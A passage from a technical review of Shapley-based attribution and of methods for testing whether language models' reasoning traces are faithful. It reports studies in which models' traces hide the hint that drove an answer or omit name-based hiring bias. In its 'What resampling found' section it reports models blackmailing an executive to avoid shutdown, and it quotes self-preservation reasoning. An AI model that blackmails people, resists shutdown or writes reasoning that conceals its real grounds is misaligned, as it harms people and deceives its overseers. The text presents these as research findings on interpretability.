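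This makes the last of the four premises true in a specific sense, but it has drawbacks. A coalition's value now reflects only whether the prediction stays the same, not how much the output changes. Computing the scores is NP-hard even for some models whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. The guarantee also has to hold for all possible values of the other inputs, realistic or not. In a photograph, someone could probably change the predicted class by altering a few patches unnaturally, so almost every patch might count as relevant.

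A version that needs less computation, sSHAP, runs the ordinary SHAP software on a model that outputs 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. On six small decision trees already known to cause trouble, SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and sSHAP did so in none. However, sSHAP is not guaranteed to avoid this error in general.

For larger models, a tool called nuSHAP tests only a sample of inputs when checking whether a coalition guarantees the prediction. The 2026 paper compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few inputs. With SHAP's scores ranked by absolute size, the average overlap was 0.84 on iris flowers, 0.31 on census data and 0 on handwritten digits. The paper's conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the iris data. Low overlap shows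 that the two value functions lead to different rankings, but not which ranking is more useful.

### When the direction of a score is reliable

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, make a more favourable case. They explain language models applied to financial text, using a fixed baseline text in place of the removed phrases. Instead of asking what scores reveal about an arbitrary model, they assume that the model behaves in some orderly way and prove that the scores reflect it:

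- If using a phrase instead of its baseline never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text, its score can't be negative.
- If one word always gives at least as high an output as another in the same place, its score is at least as high too.
- If using phrase A with B at its baseline always gives at least as high an output as the reverse, A scores at least as high as B.
- If a phrase always raises one model's output at least as much as another's, its score is at least as high for the first model.

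Similar guarantees have also been proved for effects that shrink or grow as the wording gets stronger, but there is none for comparing two different phrases in two different models.

This can work well, as in Chen and Guo's example of a classifier that assigns companies to industries. They describe a firm as "a leading AI lending marketplace" and explain the probabilities the classifier gives for technology and finance. The baseline is the same description with both "AI" and "lending" deleted.

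| Class and word | Shapley value | Effect with the other word present | Effect with the other word absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology, "AI" | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Technology, "lending" | −0.22 | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| Finance, "AI" | −0.31 | −0.49 | −0.13 |
| Finance, "lending" | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Each word changes the probability in the same direction in both contexts, so the signs are reliable. The sizes are close for technology but not for finance, where deleting "AI" from the full text raises the probability by 0.49 rather than 0.31.

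Comparing scores between two texts can be more misleading. In a sentence about a company's earnings, replacing "strong" (score 0.95) with "stable" (0.57) lowered the sentence's sentiment only from 0.94 to 0.87, because the score for "earnings" rose by most of the difference between the two words' scores.

The guarantees also hold in only one direction. A phrase that raises the output in every context gets a positive score, but a positive score doesn't imply that the phrase always raises the output. Chen and Guo sometimes reason from scores to behaviour. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" scored 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and they cite their result about pairs of phrases to conclude that the margin matters more. To apply that result, they would first need to check the model's outputs in every context. With a fixed baseline, the relevant contexts are the combinations of actual and baseline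 phrases, so an exact Shapley calculation already produces the outputs needed for this check.

In their largest experiment, Chen and Guo asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risks in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10. It gave Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report a 10. Over 30 runs, the section on credit risks got 4.04 points on average, the section on market and liquidity risks got 2.75, and four other sections shared the rest. The bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates and a run on its deposits, and Chen and Guo think the scores capture these dangers. But the model's training data may have included the failure. Also, because 10 is the highest possible rating, deleting the market and liquidity section might lower the rating by much less than 2.75.

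### Choosing between a test and a score

A direct test is better for questions about particular changes:

- **Would the answer change if this word were different?** Run the model on the edited text, several times if it samples its output.
- **Does the output rise or fall when this region gets slightly brighter?** Use the gradient for very small changes and a few extra runs for larger ones.
- **Does the classifier respond to a hospital tag?** Add the tag to images without it and count how often the prediction switches, as Adebayo and colleagues did.
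- **Can either of two documents replace the other?** Run the model with both, with each alone and with neither.
- **Could any value in this range change the prediction?** Sample the range, or use a solver if the model is small enough and the answer has to be certain.

A Shapley summary is reasonable for other purposes:

- **Dividing a total.** A risk rating can be split among the sections of a report if the parts have to add up and the reader knows the baseline.
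- **Comparing a phrase's effect on two classes.** By linearity, the difference between its two scores is its score for the difference between the two outputs.
- **Describing a model with known structure.** If the model is nearly additive, or a phrase moves the output in the same direction in every context, the signs can be informative.
- **Deciding what to test first.** High scores can suggest which of 196 patches to examine, as long as nobody rules out the patches that scored zero.

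## Attribution scores as evidence of a model's reasoning

Suppose a language model gets a multiple-choice chemistry question with the note "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". It answers B with the note and C without it, but its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, discusses only chemistry. An attribution method that gives the note most of the credit for "B" correctly identifies which input mattered. But the score doesn't show how the network used the note, or whether the trace gives the actual reasons for the answer.

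### Dependence, mechanism and disclosure

| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence: the output depends on this input | The note changes the answer from C to B | Runs with and without the note, repeated if the model samples its text |
| Mechanism: the network's internal computation used the input in a certain way | The network copies the letter at the end, or the note affects which facts it recalls along the way | Changes to internal activity, or a block on one route, with the predicted effect on the answer |
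| Disclosure: the written reasoning states the real grounds | The trace argues from chemistry and omits the professor | Causes established by intervention, compared with the reasons in the trace |

SHAP scores bear only on dependence, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what they can prove even about that.

The example follows an experiment by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*. They found 40 questions where such a hint made a wrong answer more likely by over ten percentage points. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, added the opening sentences of that trace, and let it finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they kept more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The text itself was therefore biased towards the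 hinted answer, which would not have happened if the model had reasoned neutrally and copied the letter at the end. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model saw a hint.

Keeping more of almost any trace that ends in B makes B more likely, whatever led the model to that answer. This gradual rise would be stronger evidence about hints if it differed from the rise in unhinted traces that reach the same wrong answer.

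*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) requires three properties of a faithful reasoning trace. The trace is sufficient if the answer can be predicted from it, complete if the prompt adds no further information about the answer, and necessary if changing the trace would change the answer. The paper estimated necessity by masking the trace when the model answered and measuring the KL divergence between the answer probabilities before and after. On questions where a hint changed the answer, language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The masking measure nevertheless rated Qwen3-8B's traces as less necessary. Gradient-based measures ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as expected.

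Both results could be correct, though Jia and colleagues take the disagreement as a fault in the masking measure. The judges measured whether the model disclosed the hint, while masking measured whether its answer needed the trace. A model that writes "the professor says B, so I choose B" discloses the hint, but it might still answer B with the trace hidden because the hint is in the prompt.

### Steps that repeat and steps that come back

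The sentences of a reasoning trace depend on one another even more than the words of a prompt do, because the model wrote each one in response to those before it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) analyses a trace about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal. It reaches 419,430 in sentence 32 and later concludes that the answer is 19. It then flags the conflict with 20, proposes checking the conversion, and confirms 419,430 in sentence 59.

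Deleting sentence 32 leaves its result, 419,430, in several later sentences, so leave-one-out would give sentence 32 little credit. Deleting every sentence that contains 419,430 would leave a text that refers to a missing calculation. One can instead cut the trace just before sentence 32 and let the model continue, but it will probably write the same sentence again.

### Three measures on one short trace

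Here is a shortened version of the trace, with invented probabilities:

1. Five digits of four bits each give 20.
2. Let me check by converting to decimal.
3. The number is 419,430 in decimal.
4. 419,430 lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so it has 19 binary digits.

Deletion removes one sentence, keeps the other three, and measures how far the probability of an immediate answer of "19" falls. Resampling lets the model rewrite the trace from a given sentence onwards and keeps only the rewrites in which that sentence has a different meaning. It then compares how often those rewrites end in 19 with how often the model reaches 19 from the original sentence. The change in expected outcome is the chance of reaching 19 after the sentence minus the chance just before it, counting every possible continuation. Before sentence 1, the chance is 0.50.

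| Sentence | Chance of 19 after it | Chance with a different sentence | Deletion | Resampling | Change in expected outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Deletion gives credit only to sentence 4, which states the result. Sentence 2 gets none because the conversion it proposed is already in the text. Resampling gives sentence 2 the most credit because the model would usually have stayed with 20 without it.

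The last two columns are related. If $s$ is the probability that the model would have written a sentence with the same meaning anyway, and such sentences have the same effect, then

$$\text{change in expected outcome} = (1 - s) \times \text{resampling effect}.$$

For sentence 4, $s$ is 0.9, so an effect of 0.50 becomes a change of 0.05. A step that is essential to the answer can therefore score almost zero on expected outcome if the model was nearly certain to write it.

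The changes in expected outcome add up to 0.50, the final chance minus the starting chance. This resembles the efficiency property of Shapley values, except that the sentences are added only in the order the model wrote them. The chance of 19 after a given sentence is also a conditional value, as in SHAP, with everything after that sentence removed. When the missing part is the end of the text, the model that wrote the trace can sample it from exactly the right distribution, which is not the case for missing image patches.

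Resampling also takes far more computation than leave-one-out. The traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would generate about 14,400 texts for a trace of that length. Leave-one-out needs 144 passes through the model, without generating text.

### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use deletion to measure how much each step of a trace depends on the prompt and on earlier steps. Their method, AttriCoT, takes the average log-probability per token of step $t$, here called $\ell_t$, and fits the linear model

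$$\ell_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, x_s + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, y_\tau.$$

Here $x_s$ is 1 if unit $s$ of the prompt is present and 0 if it is deleted, and $y_\tau$ is defined the same way for earlier step $\tau$. The coefficients are the scores. AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time by default.

With this default, the linear model gives the same scores as leave-one-out, unless an optional penalty is used to shrink the coefficients. The full text determines the sum of the constant and all the coefficients. Deleting a unit removes its coefficient from that sum, so the coefficient equals the resulting fall in log-probability. A version that also deletes random pairs of units uses twice as many passes, but its results were at most about 1% better.

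Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on traces from four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each step, they deleted up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the step's log-probability fell. The closest competitor was the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which hides a sentence from attention and measures the KL divergence in the predictions for later tokens. The table shows AttriCoT's advantage over the stronger of two versions of that method.

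| Dataset | Kind of problem | Gain, range over four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3% to 19% |
| MATH500 | Harder mathematics | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from 14 fields | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −0.2% to 4% |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 15–30% on GSM8K, which is more than the comparison with the stronger version supports. The test is also partly circular because it deletes units and measures log-probability, as AttriCoT does. The masking method does neither.

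AttriCoT gives evidence of dependence between pieces of one fixed text, and Wei and colleagues state that they do not study the model's internal reasoning. However, they found that the prompt's relative influence fell early in the traces and rose again in the middle or later, which they interpret as the model checking its answer against the question. This interpretation is a claim about mechanism, and they plan further work to test it.

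### What resampling found

Bogdan and colleagues resampled 20 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model worked on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had larger effects on the answer than sentences that calculated. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, calculations appeared to matter most. In a trace about a base-16 number, this method didn't show the importance of sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number, because that decision doesn't yet supply the result.

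Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with masking. Across pairs of sentences, the two measures had a positive rank correlation in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, since resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that masking tries to exclude. The agreement is too weak to justify replacing resampling with masking to save computation, though Bogdan and colleagues regard it as substantial.

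They also found that some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often the ones that state plans. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads chosen at random. This shows that the heads matter for solving such problems, but it doesn't show what they contributed to any particular reasoning trace.

*Thought Branches* applies resampling to a scenario where a model acting as a company's assistant learns that an executive will shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail. Because a model can express a deleted idea again later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole trace. They call the number of attempts needed the idea's resilience.

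Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing the idea hardly changed what the models did, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. A reader who took the traces at face value would probably have named self-preservation as the motive. The result is evidence that the self-preservation sentences did not disclose the real reasons for the models' behavior. It doesn't settle the mechanism because, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge, something like self-preservation could affect the internal computation without depending on those sentences.

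They also compared two ways of editing a trace. The first was to insert sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back, which were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model in another context. These insertions had small and unstable effects on blackmail. The second was to sample continuations from the model at that point and choose one with the intended meaning. This had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

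In the blackmail traces, 62% to 65% of the inserted sentences changed the plan in the surrounding text, compared with 67% of the resampled ones, but the models seem to have returned to their original course later. This is a problem for anyone who concludes from a failed edit that the trace doesn't matter. Resampled sentences may also have had a larger effect because a sentence the model writes in context can express doubt and begin a new plan, while a handwritten one may express only the doubt.

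Resampling can also link an unmentioned input to the text of a trace. In another experiment, a model decided whether to interview a job candidate, and only the name and email address varied. The traces almost never mentioned the candidate's ethnicity or gender as a reason, but in a regression, differences in the kinds of sentences they contained accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and white male names. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

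### Two checks that look alike

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use 50 resamples at each step to measure the change in expected outcome. In one long trace on a geometry problem, a step that raises the possibility of an error in the problem setup doesn't change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. A later step containing the words "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raises that chance from about 52% to 94%.

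With 50 resamples, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the jump is far too large to be noise, though a ten-point change between two neighbouring steps could easily be. Du and colleagues therefore look for lasting shifts across many steps, and call a step consequential if it probably changed the chance by more than ten points.

Du and colleagues had language models act as judges, reading traces from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and identifying the consequential steps. Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential, and judges scored higher when they ranked those steps above the rest. Because the labels are noisy, Du and colleagues estimated the best score one could expect by using half of the resamples to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge without special training scored about one-ninth of this ceiling. After training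 on such labels, models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces with wrong answers, where the ceiling was about 0.6, and 0.065 to 0.10 on traces with correct answers, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64.

These results are strong evidence that the judges tested can't reliably tell which steps matter, but they don't prove that the text lacks the information. The second check in the geometry trace names the point that really was misplaced, so a reader who worked through the coordinates might have recognised that the check mattered.

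Du and colleagues also gave Qwen3-1.7B moral questions, sometimes with a cue suggesting the answer. A consequential step appeared in 58% of traces without the cue but only 15% of those with it. In most cued traces, no sentence changed the outcome much, not even one that mentioned the cue, so a trace can state the real reason for an answer without affecting that answer.

A high chance of a correct answer at the first step doesn't necessarily mean that the model has already solved the problem, though. When Qwen3-1.7B was allowed to write longer traces, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write, but it may equally have relied on the trace to calculate answers that it was almost certain to get right.

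### Comparing the answer with the explanation

CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, uses Shapley values to compare a model's answer with its own explanation. For each generated token $t$, it divides the score of input token $j$ by the sum of the absolute scores:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}.$$

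It averages these ratios separately over the tokens of the answer and those of the explanation, then compares the two resulting lists. The score is 1 if the lists match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

In the professor example, suppose the note gets 0.8 of the credit for the answer and the question gets 0.2. The note may also have led the model to write chemical arguments for B, so the credit for the explanation could be split the same way. CC-SHAP would then be 1 even though the explanation never mentions the professor. The method compares how much each input affects the answer with how much it affects the wording of the explanation, but it doesn't check what the explanation says about those inputs.

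Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Self-consistency may not even be necessary. For example, an instruction to write explanations in French will strongly affect the explanation and perhaps not the answer, but the explanation can still be true.

Sampling error is another concern. For 100 input tokens, the method uses 201 coalitions, so two estimates for the same answer would probably differ. Across 11 open models and five tasks, CC-SHAP and earlier tests of explanations gave widely different results for the same models and data. Chat models were more self-consistent than their base models.

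In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank applied the method to four models that take images and text. Text contributed more than the image to both answers and explanations. The image's share was larger for explanations than for answers, especially when the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. This might only be because an explanation describes the picture, while an answer can be a single word. Most of the four models were less self-consistent than text-only models.

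### Tracing influence through the text

The prompt can also influence the answer indirectly, through the trace. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) accounts for this with a method called CAGE. CAGE applies an existing attribution method to every generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The rescaled scores are the weights of links from earlier sentences to later ones. Multiplying the weights along each path from the prompt to the answer, then adding up the paths, gives the prompt's total influence on the answer.

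Suppose an intermediate step gets 0.9 of its influence from prompt sentence $p_1$ and 0.1 from $p_2$. The answer gets 0.1 directly from $p_1$, 0.2 directly from $p_2$ and 0.7 from the step. If we count only direct links, $p_2$ ranks above $p_1$. If we also count influence through the step, $p_1$ gets 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and $p_2$ gets 0.27.

The multiplication assumes that each step passes on whatever influence it received. If $p_1$ affected only the style of the intermediate step, and the answer used only a number from that step, $p_1$ would still get most of the credit. Rescaling also turns raw scores of 0.002 and 0.001 into 2/3 and 1/3, which makes the sentence seem to depend heavily on both inputs.

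On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, CAGE improved coverage of the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Coverage is higher when all relevant sentences get roughly equal credit, and CAGE's spreading of influence over paths may help produce this even if the model did not use the sentences equally. CAGE also outperformed the same attribution methods without the graph in every deletion test. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the internal computation, and its scores are best read as estimates of dependence.

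The choice of which paths of influence to count can greatly change an attribution ranking. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph in which an officer's cap is important evidence for the answer. For the same model and response, the cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches when only direct influence is counted, 51st along the strongest path, and 2nd when all paths are included. Covering the cap and letting the model reason again would test more directly whether the answer depends on it.

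### Shapley scores for worked examples

In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) score the mathematical expressions in a prompt's worked examples. They assume little redundancy between expressions, although a line such as "15 + 2 = 17" often repeats the result of the line before. They then count the expressions with positive average scores and correlate this count with the model's accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.51, 0.33 and 0.31 for three models. It ranged from −0.63 to 0.82 across datasets and numbers of examples, and was negative in 8 of 45 cases.

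As printed, SalaMAnder's value function multiplies the average log-probability of the output by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Log-probabilities are negative, so a wrong answer would get a value of 0, which is higher than the value of a correct one. The paper also describes the first term as an average of logits, which can be positive, so the experiments may have used another scale. Even with a corrected value function, SalaMAnder would measure whether expressions in a prompt help the model to answer, not whether the model's written reasoning matches its computation.

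### Experiments that could be run

Several of these disagreements come down to experiments that researchers could run on open models.

- **How does a hint reach the answer?** Record the network's internal activity with and without the professor's note. Replace the hinted activity with the unhinted activity only while the model writes the trace, then only while it writes the final letter, and see which replacement restores C. Running the transplant test on unhinted traces that end in B would provide the missing comparison.
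- **Does the model already have the answer?** At each sentence, force an immediate answer and also let the model continue. If it usually succeeds when it continues but fails when forced, it probably needs the remaining text.
- **Which measure finds the step that matters?** Train a small model on traces in which one sentence contains a random number that determines the answer, and repeat that number later in half of them. Check that the model really uses it, then compare deletion, masking and resampling. The repeated cases would show how each measure handles redundancy.
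- **Does CC-SHAP respond to disclosure?** Collect explanations of the same answer that mention a hint and others that omit it, and compare their scores. Repeating the calculation for one answer with new coalitions would show how much of any difference is noise.
- **Why do resampled edits work better?** Match handwritten and resampled sentences for length and content, including any new plan they propose. If the difference in effect remains, the model is responding to how naturally the sentence fits its own text.
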